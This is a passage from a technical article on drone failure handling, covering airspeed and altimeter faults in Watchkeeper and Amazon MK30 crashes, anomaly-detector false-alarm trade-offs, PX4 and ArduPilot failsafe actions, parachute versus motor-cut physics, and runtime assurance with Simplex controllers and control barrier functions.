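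The fixed thresholds worked as their designers intended, but they triggered more than 30 emergency manoeuvres in the last ten minutes, all based on unreliable readings. Comparing the sensors helped less than the designers had expected because both probes were in the same cloud. The designers had thought it highly improbable that both would block at once, and had left out the water traps that helicopters commonly have.

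WK042's motion model came closest to saving it. The computer used the throttle setting, nose angle, engine speed and air density to estimate the expected pressure, and used this estimate to reject bad readings. But it was not allowed to fly on the estimate. When it had rejected all four pressure readings, it went back to using their average. The panel built its own method of estimating airspeed from the satellite track and compass heading, and showed with Watchkeeper flight data that the idea could work.

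The panel also found that Thales did not fully understand how its aircraft rejected readings. In data from a flight in January 2016, some readings met the written conditions for rejection, but the computer kept using them. An internal investigation then found extra conditions in the software that Thales had not known about. The panel concluded that nobody could be sure how well the software protected the aircraft. There had been earlier evidence of the danger in July 2012, when a single blocked probe made another Watchkeeper level off repeatedly while climbing. Engineers had since changed the rules for rejecting readings.

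On many other aircraft, a pilot who distrusted the airspeed reading could have held the wings level and set the engine to a safe power. Watchkeeper's crew had no manual controls, so they could only send commands to the same computer.

### Did rain bring down two Amazon aircraft?

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 drones crashed at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The first cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres), and the second did the same four minutes later at 183 feet (56 metres), according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). The article is a Bloomberg report based on documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator. It says a software update had made the drones' lidars, which measure distance with laser light, more prone to false readings in rain.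 The lidars wrongly indicated that the drones were on the ground, so the software stopped the propellers.

The rain is doubtful. FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report, which came after the documents that Bloomberg described, found no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's record for one of the crashes, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" and does not mention rain. It lists the weather as good enough for visual flying, which would not exclude a light shower. All these accounts agree on the software update and the false altitude reading.

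If it was raining, the update had narrowed the aircraft's design limits without anyone realising, and the aircraft then flew outside them. If it was dry, the aircraft stayed within its limits, and a monitor for bad weather would have made no difference. Either way, comparing sensor readings could have caught the error, because a barometer or satellite receiver would have shown that the aircraft was more than 50 metres up.

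The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, had such a check. Two metal prongs under the aircraft pressed switches on landing, and Futurism's *Droning On* cites a source's claim that the software originally confirmed a landing only when two of three sensors agreed. If the three were the lidar and the two switches, a false lidar reading alone could not have stopped the motors. Amazon dropped the prongs from the MK30, much as Thales had done with Watchkeeper's landing gear switch. According to a summary on Slashdot, an Amazon spokesperson said the company had found ways to replicate the missing sensors, but whatever replaced them did not prevent these two crashes.

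The four-minute gap suggests monitoring crashes across the whole fleet, which no single aircraft can do. Two aircraft with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, so an unexplained crash is strong evidence that every other aircraft of the type in the air is also at risk. In October 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, the second while the crane's operator was still looking into the first collision. A fleet operator can prevent a repeat by stopping all flights after one unexplained loss, even before finding the cause, though the aircraft already flying still need somewhere safe to land.

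### How well do detectors work on conditions they have not met?

Detectors for unexpected conditions are hard to test because researchers have to choose the conditions themselves. Tan, Minn and colleagues (2025) partly addressed this problem in *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* by training their system, RADD, only on normal flights. RADD combines 44 rules with five learned models. Most of the rules came from software that searched flight logs for relationships that nearly always held in a given phase of flight, such as zero throttle before take-off. Experts supplied others, including a two-second limit on the delay between a command and the aircraft's response. RADD raises an alarm if the flight breaks any rule or if most of the learned models classify the data as abnormal.

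All the tests took place in a simulator. The percentages are shares of log entries, each a snapshot of the aircraft at one moment.

| Simulated condition | Rules alone | Learned models alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind too strong to finish the flight | 99.4% | 75.1% | 99.4% |
| Weaker wind, flight finished | 96.9% | 1.2% | 96.9% |
| Motors limited to 70% | 28.1% | 64.3% | 68.1% |
| Roll reading stuck at maximum | 100% | 100% | 100% |
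| Barometer status stuck at zero | 100% | 2.5% | 100% |
| Engine shut off in flight | 98.6% | 91.9% | 98.6% |
| Normal flight (false alarms) | 2.3% | 0.6% | 2.3% |

The learned models nearly always missed the weaker wind, probably because it disturbed the aircraft steadily and the data looked consistent. They also missed the dead barometer, because a constant value contains no sudden change. A rule stating what the barometer's status should be caught that fault easily. The learned models did much better on the weak motors, which broke few rules. The combination of rules and learned models averages 93.8 per cent across the six conditions, but that figure depends heavily on which conditions Tan and colleagues picked. It would be much lower with three more faults like the weak motors and one fewer stuck sensor.

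The test conditions were unfamiliar in the sense that the training data did not include them. But the same team wrote the rules and chose the tests, and a rule about normal ranges is well suited to catching a sensor stuck at an extreme value. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations do not cover all possible faults. In a stricter test, outsiders would invent the conditions after the team had finalized its rules.

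If 2.3 per cent of entries trigger a false alarm and the errors are independent, a flight with 100 entries has a 91 per cent chance of at least one. Tan and colleagues found that their false alarms were mostly isolated, and suggest waiting for several abnormal entries in a row before raising an alarm. With independent errors, requiring three would cut the false alarm rate to about 1 in 80,000 for any given run of three. But the system took about 1.3 seconds to analyse each entry on the small computer they used, so three would take about four seconds, and a multirotor that loses all power at 120 metres hits the ground in five.

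*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that learns from dangerous flights. It predicts the aircraft's state a short time ahead and measures how far the prediction is from states in simulated flights that ended badly. It converts this distance into a number between 0 and 1, and alerts the pilot if that number exceeds the share of dangerous flights the user is willing to miss. In tests on 500 simulated flights, with monitors built from 50 dangerous flights each, the actual miss rate stayed below the chosen limit.

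The method comes with a mathematical guarantee, which is rare in this field, but the guarantee assumes that future dangerous flights will resemble the examples as closely as the examples resemble one another. If a danger is unlike any of the 50 examples, the aircraft's state will be far from all of them and the monitor will treat the flight as safe. The lowest miss rate a user can choose also depends on the number of examples. With 50, the standard formula gives a minimum of 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent, unless the monitor sounds the alarm all the time. The guarantee covers only missed dangers, so a user who demands few misses may get many false alarms.

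Detectors can also need retuning for each type of aircraft. The blade-damage detector in *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* was tested on a second aircraft, a small quadcopter, after its models of healthy and damaged flight had been fitted to data from that aircraft. It scored a damaged sample higher than a healthy one 98.6 per cent of the time, though damage was also easier to detect on the quadcopter. The result is little evidence of how well the detector would work with kinds of damage or weather missing from the data.

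### One real alarm in a hundred

Even a detector far better than any of these would mostly raise false alarms if the conditions it looks for are rare. Suppose one flight in 10,000 leaves the design limits, and a detector catches 99 per cent of these flights but also raises an alarm on 1 per cent of normal ones. Over 10,000 flights, it will almost certainly catch the one dangerous flight, but it will also raise about 100 false alarms. Only about 1 per cent of its alarms will therefore be real.

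If each alarm leads to an emergency landing, 100 sound aircraft will come down away from their planned landing sites for every one that needed to. Raising the alarm threshold reduces these needless landings, but the monitor then misses more real dangers. Suppose the monitor gives every flight a danger score, and the scores of normal and dangerous flights form two bell curves of equal width. The table shows this trade-off for a million flights, 100 of which leave the design limits.

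| False alarm rate on normal flights | Needless landings | Dangerous flights missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 18 |

The right threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a needless landing. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent prevents about 1,800 needless landings for each extra miss. Cutting it further to 0.01 per cent prevents only about 80. An operator who considers one miss as bad as 500 needless landings should therefore choose 0.1 per cent. A needless landing may waste an afternoon's work over open farmland but may injure someone over a city, so the same aircraft may need different thresholds in different places.

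Real detectors can face a much harsher trade-off between detection and false alarms. Tan and colleagues also tested an earlier system, DronLomaly, a neural network that predicts the next readings and raises an alarm when the actual ones differ too much. At its most sensitive setting, it flagged 84 per cent of the entries in the strongest wind but also wrongly flagged 38 per cent of normal entries. At its least sensitive setting, it still wrongly flagged 13 per cent of normal entries and caught only 5 per cent of those in the strongest wind. DronLomaly was a rival to Tan and colleagues' own system, so its designers might have got better results from it.

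If a second monitor were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, raising an alarm only when both detect danger would cut the false alarms in 10,000 flights from 100 to one and still catch 98 per cent of the dangerous flights. But the mistakes may not be independent, because a single gust or bad sensor can cause errors in both monitors.

Knowing the flying conditions also helps in judging an alarm. If one flight in 100 leaves the limits, as might happen on days of freezing cloud, half of the original monitor's alarms are real. WK042's crew had a forecast of thickening cloud and rain, and at 10:39 the computer rejected some pressure readings. An airspeed alarm after that was far more likely to be real than the same alarm on a clear day.

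## What should the aircraft do once something is wrong?

An alarm helps only if the aircraft then responds suitably. Engineers call this response a fallback action. The manufacturer or operator has to choose it before take-off, without knowing which part will fail or what will be under the aircraft when it does.

### From flying on to falling

There are seven main options, listed here roughly from the mildest to the most drastic.

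| Action | What must still work | Where it becomes dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with reduced function | Enough thrust and control to fly, and a good position estimate | Over people, if one more fault would bring the aircraft down |
| Hold (hover or circle) | Position, power and control | With a failing battery, or in the path of other aircraft |
| Return | Position, a correct home point, power for the trip and a clear path | Among trees and buildings, or into a strong headwind |
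| Divert to a nearer site | The same, plus knowledge of the site | Where people have moved onto the site |
| Land now | Control and power for the descent, and position to avoid drifting | Over water, roads and crowds |
| Release a parachute | The parachute, its trigger and enough height for it to open | In strong wind, or near roads and power lines |
| Cut the motors | The switch that cuts them | Anywhere with people below |

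Further down the table, the aircraft generally needs fewer working parts, but the action does more harm if nothing was really wrong.

An aircraft with six propellers can often continue after losing a motor. According to *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the open-source autopilot PX4 can leave a failed motor out of its calculations and can also switch off the motor directly opposite to keep the aircraft balanced. If six motors can together lift twice the aircraft's weight, the remaining four can lift 1.33 times its weight, which is enough to fly home gently. On a four-propeller aircraft with the same lift-to-weight ratio, the remaining two motors could only just hold it up at full power, with no power left for steering.

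Some winged aircraft carry extra propellers for vertical take-off. If such an aircraft can no longer fly on its wings, PX4 can switch it to hovering flight. The operator can block this switch above a chosen height, because a long descent in hover may itself drain the battery and cause a crash.

Holding gives a remote pilot time to look at the problem, but it uses power. The aircraft carrying blood samples in the earlier example landed on the sports field with three seconds of power left. If it had hovered for five seconds first, it would have run out of power 4 metres above the grass.

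Returning home is risky because the aircraft may take a path it has never flown. In 2017 AOPA, an American pilots' association, published a pilot's account of flying a multirotor through gaps in a tree canopy so narrow that the propellers trimmed the leaves. He lost track of the distance and reached a preset limit. The aircraft climbed to 5 metres, headed straight for home and hit the trees before he could take over. Every part had worked, and the aircraft had followed his programming. A greater return height might not have helped, since the aircraft could have hit branches on the way up. Hovering would have been safer, and the pilot recommends considering a hover and an alarm on the control station when flying close to people or obstacles.

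Diverting to another site shortens the trip, but the aircraft needs information about that site. Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts point out in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) that the closest site is not always the safest, and that information about people and vehicles may be incomplete or out of date. For example, a stored map can show a sports field but not whether a match is on.

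Landing on the spot avoids the trip, but the aircraft comes down on whatever is below. In the AOPA account, the low-battery fallback on a DJI Mavic, a small camera drone, landed it in water. The pilot could have prevented this by taking back control, but he did not know the system well enough to do so quickly.

### When the control link fails

An aircraft that loses its link is still in working order, so it can usually wait before responding. PX4 waits for a short timeout to make sure the link is gone. If the pilot was flying manually, the aircraft keeps following the last stick position during this time, so the timeout has to be short. With a half-second timeout, an aircraft moving at 15 metres per second travels 7.5 metres on an old command.

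By default, the aircraft then holds for a set number of seconds in case the link comes back. Operators can lengthen this delay for long-range flights, where brief interruptions are common. If the link does not return, the aircraft takes the action the operator chose, such as returning or landing. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes a similar sequence in another open autopilot. A fixed-wing aircraft first enters a "short failsafe", in which it can circle to try to recover the signal, and then a "long failsafe" with a lasting response.

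Operators can also let the aircraft finish its planned route, an option that the ground station program QGroundControl lists for ArduPilot. This can be safer than returning because someone has usually checked the planned route for obstacles, while the straight line home may cross houses. But operators cannot warn the aircraft if a police helicopter enters the area as it continues.

None of this starts unless the aircraft detects the loss. At Lydd, a ground station that had lost its control systems kept sending its heartbeat signal, so the aircraft kept circling when it could have flown home.

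### When several alarms coincide

PX4 lets the operator choose an action for each kind of alarm. If several alarms coincide, the aircraft takes the most severe of the chosen actions. The actions, from least to most severe, are warning, hold, return, land, stopping the motors and flight termination. For example, if the operator has chosen "return" for the loss of the pilot's hand controller and "land" for the loss of the ground station, the aircraft lands when it loses both.

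In PX4, stopping the motors is separate from flight termination. Stopping the motors only cuts the power, while flight termination switches every output to a preset value, which can release a parachute or set a fixed-wing aircraft's controls for a glide.

Giving more severe actions priority makes sense because they usually need less to work. An aircraft with a nearly empty battery, for example, cannot fly back. But the more severe action is not always safer. If an aircraft loses both links over a lake while it still has plenty of power, the same rule would make it come down in the water.

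PX4 also has a fixed sequence for an autonomous aircraft that loses its position. The aircraft first tries to return, which requires its global position and the location of its home point. If it lacks either, it tries to land, which requires only an estimate of its movement relative to some starting point. If it lacks that too, it descends without controlling where it comes down. During this descent, a multirotor stays level and drifts with the wind. A descent from 120 metres at 2 metres per second takes 60 seconds, so a wind of 10 metres per second could carry the aircraft nearly 600 metres.

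The operator sets three levels of remaining battery charge. The recommended PX4 settings trigger a warning at the first, a return at the second and an immediate landing at the third. Fixed levels do not account for the aircraft's distance from home. Suppose an aircraft can fly for 20 minutes at 10 metres per second and needs one minute to land. If it turns back with 25 per cent of its charge left, it has five minutes of flying time, enough to return from 2.4 kilometres away and land. From 4 kilometres, it would have to turn back with about 38 per cent left.

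PX4 has a "distance-aware" return that makes this comparison continuously. It needs an estimate of the remaining flight time, which for many batteries depends on the operator entering the battery's capacity. If the operator leaves the capacity at its default of −1 ("not set"), the distance-aware return never triggers on an aircraft with such a battery, and PX4 gives no warning that the protection is missing.

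Several other protections are off until somebody turns them on. By default, PX4 takes no action in high wind and does not terminate a flight when it detects a failure in the air. These defaults are defensible for software that runs on many kinds of aircraft, since a termination function with the wrong settings could bring down a healthy aircraft. But operators who see the protections in the documentation may assume that they are already on.

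Operators can check how their settings interact before they fly. PX4's *Failsafe State Machine Simulation* runs the aircraft's decision code in a web browser, where users can switch alarms on and off to see what the aircraft would do. A dozen alarms make 66 pairs, few enough to test in an afternoon. The simulation shows which action the software would choose, but not whether trees would block the aircraft's path.

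ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe* describes an alarm that sounds if the voltage stays below a threshold for ten seconds or if the remaining charge falls too low. The recommended action is to return, or to land if the aircraft has no good position estimate. Another option, SmartRTL, retraces the outward path, which might have saved the multirotor in the trees. Operators can set a second, lower threshold with its own action, usually landing. They can also choose to cut the motors, which ArduPilot calls dangerous and wrong in most cases.

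ArduPilot operators can also set exceptions, one of which lets an aircraft that is already landing continue. An accident near Lode in Cambridgeshire on 4 October 2024 shows why this is needed. The AAIB reports that a Holybro X500, a four-propeller aircraft, began its low-voltage emergency landing while its pilot was landing it. The procedure begins with a climb to 15 metres. The pilot saw a climb he had not commanded and cut the power, and the aircraft fell about 6 metres.

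An ArduPilot user describes a similar case in the forum post *Battery failsafe after touchdown when landing on RTL*. The battery alarm triggered just as the aircraft touched down at the end of a return, so it took off again, climbed 3 to 5 metres and landed a second time. According to ArduPilot's current documentation, a battery alarm has no effect on an aircraft that is already returning or landing, so the user may have had older software.

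### Cut the motors or open a parachute?

An aircraft that can no longer control its flight may have only the last two actions in the table left. Suppose a 5-kilogram multirotor is flying at a height of 120 metres and a speed of 15 metres per second, in a wind of 10 metres per second. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out air resistance during the fall and the time the parachute takes to open.

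If a 5-kilogram aircraft flying at 15 metres per second cuts its motors at a height of 120 metres, it falls for √(2 × 120 ÷ 9.81) = 4.9 seconds and travels 15 × 4.9 = 74 metres forwards. Its height and forward motion give it an impact energy of 5 × 9.81 × 120 + ½ × 5 × 15², or about 6,400 joules. Under a parachute that lowers it at 5 metres per second, it takes 24 seconds to come down and drifts 240 metres in a wind of 10 metres per second. Its impact energy is then ½ × 5 × (5² + 10²), or about 310 joules.

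| | Motors cut | Parachute |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the ground | 4.9 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Landing point | 74 metres ahead | 240 metres downwind |
| Speed on landing | 51 metres per second | 11 metres per second |
| Energy on landing | About 6,400 joules | About 310 joules |

If the operator has cleared the ground for 100 metres in every direction, cutting the motors is better than opening the parachute. The aircraft hits hard but lands inside the cleared area, whereas the parachute would carry it well outside. Over a town with people everywhere, the parachute is better because the aircraft lands with about a twentieth of the energy.

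An aircraft descending by parachute could still kill someone. It hits with 310 joules, the same energy as if it had dropped from 6.4 metres. It also moves 2 metres sideways for every metre it sinks, so an aircraft 1 metre across covers about 4.6 metres of ground while at head height or below, compared with 1.6 metres in the steep fall. This makes it nearly three times as likely to hit someone in a crowd.

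Air resistance would narrow the difference in energy. If the aircraft cannot fall faster than 30 metres per second, it hits the ground with about 2,250 joules after the motors are cut, still seven times the energy of the parachute landing. If the system takes two seconds to detect the failure and open the canopy, the parachute is useless below 20 metres, because an aircraft falling from a hover drops that far before the canopy opens.

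Small aircraft can also seriously injure people. At a light show in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024, several drones lost control and descended rapidly. One struck a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*.

The parachute may also fail when the aircraft needs it. The AAIB (2025) investigated the crash of a Phoenix Wings Orca, a winged aircraft with electric motors. The aircraft took off under one pilot's control while a safety pilot's hand controller was still set to "disarm", which switches the motors off. When the aircraft came within range of that controller, a software bug allowed its disarm signal to take effect. The motors lost power and the aircraft stalled. The same event disabled the emergency parachute, and the aircraft fell from 60 metres.

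Switching off the parachute along with the motors makes sense on the ground, where an accidental release could injure a mechanic, but in the air it disabled the parachute just as the aircraft started to need it. PX4's disarm action similarly stops the motors without releasing a parachute. PX4 can also check that a parachute system is present and healthy, but such a check would not detect that a disarm signal will switch the parachute off.

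### Durham and Salisbury Plain

The show drone that climbed out of its formation at Durham illustrates how much room a motor cut needs. Its motors cut out at 196 metres, outside its geofence (the boundary stored in its software), and it landed 50 metres beyond the cleared ground. That ground extended 60 metres in every direction from a flying area about 50 metres across, according to the AAIB's *Uvify IFO* (2025).

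A fall from 196 metres takes 6.3 seconds without air resistance. An aircraft moving sideways at more than 9.5 metres per second would cross a 60-metre margin in that time. In a fall from 100 metres, it would have to move sideways at 13 metres per second to cross the same margin. With air resistance, the fall lasts longer and the wind has more time to push the aircraft sideways.

Cutting the motors was better than letting the aircraft climb away, but the cleared area was too small for a fall from that height. The AAIB does not explain how the geofence detected the climb when the aircraft's own height estimate was wrong. The operator is using a larger cleared area until it finds a fix with the manufacturers, and is inspecting the motors on all its aircraft for wear.

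A geofence that acts only at the boundary cannot stop the aircraft from crossing it. PX4 starts its action after the aircraft has crossed the line, so the 5-kilogram aircraft in the example would land 74 metres outside it after a motor cut. The development version of PX4 adds an inner boundary that triggers a milder action, such as hold. The gap between the two boundaries must be at least the multirotor's stopping distance, which is its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate. For an aircraft flying at 15 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared, the gap must be at least 37.5 metres, plus a margin for wind and position errors.

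On 11 December 2025, an experimental fixed-wing aircraft was flying over the Salisbury Plain military training area in Wiltshire. According to the AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026), the ground station lost command and control shortly after launch, and the aircraft did not stay within its geofence. After attempts to restore accurate navigation failed, the operator confirmed that the aircraft was not over a populated area and manually terminated the flight. The aircraft dropped vertically and was wrecked, but nobody was hurt.

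The fault was in a new navigation module, built by the operator, that combined camera-based navigation with the logic for switching to other sources, such as satellite navigation. When the module failed, the aircraft could no longer switch to those sources, so it may have had a good satellite signal that it could not use. The operator has since built a switching function into the flight control system and added a clear alert for the remote pilot. The operator could not establish whether the original fault was in hardware or software.

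The geofence failed along with the navigation because it depends on the aircraft's position to detect a boundary crossing. The termination command still worked, even though the crew had lost normal control. The AAIB's report doesn't specify whether the command used a separate radio channel, which would be the most useful detail for other designers.

### Eighty-nine aircraft in Sydney

On 25 May 2026, a drone show at the Vivid Sydney festival lost 89 of its roughly 1,000 aircraft over Cockle Bay, part of Sydney Harbour. Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB (2026), is examining the losses, which it lists as collisions with water and ground. It has not published a cause, so the explanation so far comes from Skymagic, which flew the show.

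In a statement quoted in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video As Nearly 90 Drones Plummet*, Skymagic blamed an "unforeseen change" in radio frequency after take-off. Some aircraft then started automatic landings because their positioning was no longer accurate enough. The pilots sent a stop command that made the fleet hover, assessed the problem, and then sent the unaffected aircraft home. Show drones often use radio corrections from the ground to fix their positions to within centimetres, so a radio problem could plausibly have made their positioning less accurate, but Skymagic has not said that this happened.

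If the account is right, hovering prevented collisions while the pilots worked out what was wrong, and returning saved about 900 aircraft. Both fallback actions depended on accurate positions, which those aircraft still had. The automatic landings also worked as their designers intended, but most ended in the harbour. Since nobody was hurt, these ditchings still count as safe failures, although expensive ones.

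The aircraft that missed the water are more worrying. Cove reports in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash sends drones falling* that six came down on boardwalks and a bridge. A harbour worker quoted in Republic World's *Sydney Sky Show Spirals As 89 Drones Crash Into Cockle Bay* said that aircraft had strayed outside their zone and fallen within metres of people he was with. The organisers said that, to their knowledge, none had landed outside the exclusion zone. Both accounts could be right if the workers were inside the exclusion zone. The recorded positions may not settle the matter, because the position data was what had gone wrong.

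When an aircraft lands because its position estimate may be wrong, the cleared area has to cover the possible position error as well as the drift during the descent.

### Returning through a mine

In *Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments*, Ryan, Badyal and colleagues designed a return function for an aircraft that inspects newly blasted mine tunnels too dangerous for people to enter. Landing on the spot after losing its link is unacceptable because nobody could safely fetch the aircraft, and its battery could ignite methane or coal dust. It has to find its way back with no satellite signal, little light and few landmarks.

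One method records every command the pilot gives and, if the link fails, plays the commands back in reverse. The aircraft then retraces its route, including any detours into side tunnels. This takes longer than a direct return, but the aircraft doesn't need a map to avoid obstacles it has already flown around.

The method assumes that the aircraft and the tunnel have not changed since the outward flight. But rocks may have fallen, and dust in the rotors can make the aircraft drift. In the main corridor, which is 9 to 11 metres wide, an aircraft that starts in the middle with a heading error of 3 degrees hits the wall after about 100 metres. The camera faces forwards, so views recorded on the way in do not match those on the way out.

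Ryan and colleagues therefore added requirements. The aircraft should use reflective markers on the corridor ceiling to find its position and steer around new obstacles. If it cannot find a path, it should fly to the nearest marker and hover there. It should land only if the link is still missing when its operating time runs out. The markers are in the main corridor, away from the newly blasted tunnels, so this is a better place to end up.

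These requirements are still largely untested. The aircraft drifted in the simulation, which confirmed the need for the markers. However, the software for finding markers, avoiding obstacles and landing did not yet run. The aircraft also could not collide with the simulated tunnel walls, and repeated runs gave different results. Ryan and colleagues conclude that their simulations were useful for early design but may provide only limited assurance for a finished design.

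### How a self-driving car stops

Designers of self-driving cars face a milder form of the problem. After a serious fault, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder, to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually a standstill. Some risk remains, because another vehicle can still hit a car that has stopped in a motorway lane.

A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared stops in ten seconds and 150 metres, and needs working brakes and some steering for that time. A multirotor descending from 120 metres at 2 metres per second takes a minute to land, and needs precise control and almost as much power as hovering throughout.

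Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, argue that designers should choose the hardware and the response to each fault together. A car that only has to stop after a fault needs fewer working sensors and computers than one that has to keep driving, so the same fault can justify a backup in one design and not in another. Their example tests the method only on invented figures for a generic car.

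A designer who promises that an aircraft will return home after any single fault has to provide backups for position, heading, power and propulsion. If the promise is only a parachute landing, the aircraft needs a parachute, a reliable trigger and a parachute power supply separate from the main battery. This makes it lighter and simpler, but it can fly only where a parachute landing is acceptable.

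### Choosing an action for each part of the route

A good fallback action depends on few working parts and, above all, does not depend on the part that has failed. The switching function on Salisbury Plain, which was inside the faulty module, broke this rule, as did the Orca's parachute. The action also has to suit the place, start early enough to finish, and do little harm if the alarm is false, as most alarms about rare dangers are.

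These requirements conflict. Cutting the motors needs the fewest working parts but does the most damage after a false alarm, while holding does almost no harm in that case but needs almost everything to work. When the fault allows time, aircraft can partly avoid this conflict by starting with a mild action and moving to a more drastic one if the problem persists.

The AOPA account advises pilots to go through each part of a flight and ask what should happen if something fails there. For a delivery that crosses farmland, a river without boats and a housing estate, the answers might look like this:

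| Part of the route | Link lost | Battery failing | Flight control lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | Hold, then return | Land | Cut the motors |
| River | Continue | Fly to the nearer bank and land | Cut the motors |
| Housing estate | Continue to the delivery site | Divert to a park | Release the parachute |

The boundaries between the rows have to allow for how far the aircraft travels as it comes down. If it is flying at 15 metres per second at a height of 120 metres, the planned response has to change from cutting the motors to opening the parachute at least 74 metres before the first house, because the aircraft keeps moving forwards as it falls. On a windy day, the parachute could carry it back over the river or on to the next street.

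The standard settings of PX4 and ArduPilot link each alarm to an action, with exceptions for some flight modes. The action does not depend on the ground below, so an operator who wants it to must change the settings during the flight or add software that does. That software needs to know the aircraft's position. If the position estimate fails, the aircraft has to use a single default action, which the operator should choose to suit the most dangerous part of the route.

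## Can a simple controller guard a complex one?

A fallback action helps only if something on the aircraft starts it in time and carries it out correctly. The software that normally flies the aircraft may itself have failed, and much of it is too complex for engineers to check completely. Learned software is especially hard to check. Sarathy, Baruah and colleagues point out in *Realizing the Promise of Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that certification depends on repeatable test results, which are difficult to get from software that can learn.

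Runtime assurance is a way to use such software anyway. The complex controller flies the aircraft most of the time, and a simple, checked controller takes over when a monitor detects danger.

### A checked controller in reserve

The original version, called the Simplex architecture, has four parts: the complex controller, the simple one, the monitor, and a switch that connects one of the controllers to the motors. The simple controller only has to keep the aircraft safe, even if it flies slowly and clumsily, so it can be small enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly.

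In *A Simplex Architecture for Intelligent and Safe Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2016), Vivekanandan, Garcia and colleagues credit the idea to a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha. They built a version for small aircraft that used two separate computers. The complex controller ran on a four-core Nvidia board under Linux, an operating system with more than 15 million lines of code. The simple one ran on an Arduino, a cheap board with a single slow core and no operating system.

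Vivekanandan and colleagues connected the real computers to a simulated aircraft and shut down the complex controller in mid-flight. The Arduino took over and the simulated flight continued. The monitor could detect a crashed program, a lost connection, a late command or an invalid one, such as a value that was not a number. But they acknowledge that it could not detect an unsafe state. It would have let through a valid, punctual command to fly into a hillside.

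### Where recovery is still possible

A monitor that watches for unsafe states has to act before the danger becomes unavoidable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet (60 centimetres) from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour (160 kilometres per hour). The car has not hit the wall yet, but no driver could stop it in time.

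A state is recoverable if the simple controller, taking over at that moment, could keep the aircraft within its limits and bring it to a condition it can maintain. Which states are recoverable depends on the controller and the aircraft. A controller that can turn as well as brake can recover from more states than one that can only brake. The switch has to happen while the aircraft's state is still recoverable, because once it isn't, even a perfectly checked simple controller will fail.

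Suppose a multirotor is flying straight towards a geofence at 20 metres per second, and the simple controller keeps it from crossing by braking to a hover. The system takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which the aircraft covers 10 metres. Braking at 4 metres per second squared then takes 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 metres. The monitor must therefore switch to the simple controller at least 60 metres from the fence. At 10 metres per second, 17.5 metres would be enough.

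Now suppose a damaged motor halves the braking to 2 metres per second squared. Braking takes 100 metres, so the aircraft needs 110 metres in all. If the monitor still switches at 60 metres, the aircraft crosses the fence at 14 metres per second and stops 50 metres beyond it, even though the monitor, the switch and the simple controller all work as designed.

Engineers can calculate the recoverable states before the flight and store them, but for a complicated aircraft this may take too much computation. Alternatively, the onboard computer can simulate the recovery repeatedly during the flight and switch to the simple controller when the simulated path only just stays within the limits. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation is easier to adapt to changes in the aircraft, because the software only has to update the figures in its model. However, a longer simulated recovery is more sensitive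 to noise and errors in the model.

Switching can also cause trouble if the monitor returns control to the complex controller too soon. Once the aircraft in the example has slowed a little, it is in a recoverable state again. The complex controller could then speed it up and trigger the switch again, and the cycle could repeat. Hobbs and colleagues call this "chatter" and warn that it can wear out actuators. A common solution is to leave the simple controller in control until the aircraft meets a separate condition, such as having turned away from the fence.

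### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A control barrier function offers a more gradual solution. Engineers define a quantity, *h*, that is zero or more when the aircraft is in a safe, recoverable state and negative when it is not. For the geofence, *h* can be the distance to the fence minus the distance the aircraft needs to stop. The software then accepts only commands that satisfy this inequality:

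d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

In words, *h* may shrink each second by no more than a fixed fraction, α, of its current value. It can fall quickly when it is large, but it must fall more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it must not fall at all. An aircraft that starts with *h* above zero therefore never goes below it, provided the model is right and an acceptable command always exists. If the complex controller's command breaks the rule, the software replaces it with the closest command that doesn't.

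For the geofence, *u* is the commanded acceleration towards the fence, which is negative when the aircraft brakes. If the aircraft is flying towards the fence at 20 metres per second, braking at 4 metres per second squared shortens its stopping distance as fast as it approaches the fence, so *h* stays constant. In general, *h* changes at −20 × (1 + *u*/4) metres per second at this speed. If α is 0.5 per second, the inequality simplifies to *u* ≤ *h*/10 − 4. The table shows what this allows at 20 metres per second, with the 10 metres the aircraft covers during the delay included in its stopping distance.

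| Distance to the fence | *h* | What the software allows |
|---|---|---|
| 160 metres | 100 metres | Acceleration of up to 6 m/s² |
| 100 metres | 40 metres | Constant speed or braking |
| 80 metres | 20 metres | Braking at 2 m/s² or more |
| 60 metres | 0 | Braking at 4 m/s² |

A Simplex switch would do nothing until the aircraft was 60 metres from the fence and then brake fully, whereas the barrier function starts to slow it at 100 metres. Slowing earlier also reduces the overshoot if the model is wrong. If the damaged motor halved the braking and the complex controller kept pushing towards the fence, the aircraft would end up about 23 metres beyond it instead of 50. It would still cross the fence because the software would calculate *h* from the wrong stopping distance.

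### The F-16's last-second recovery

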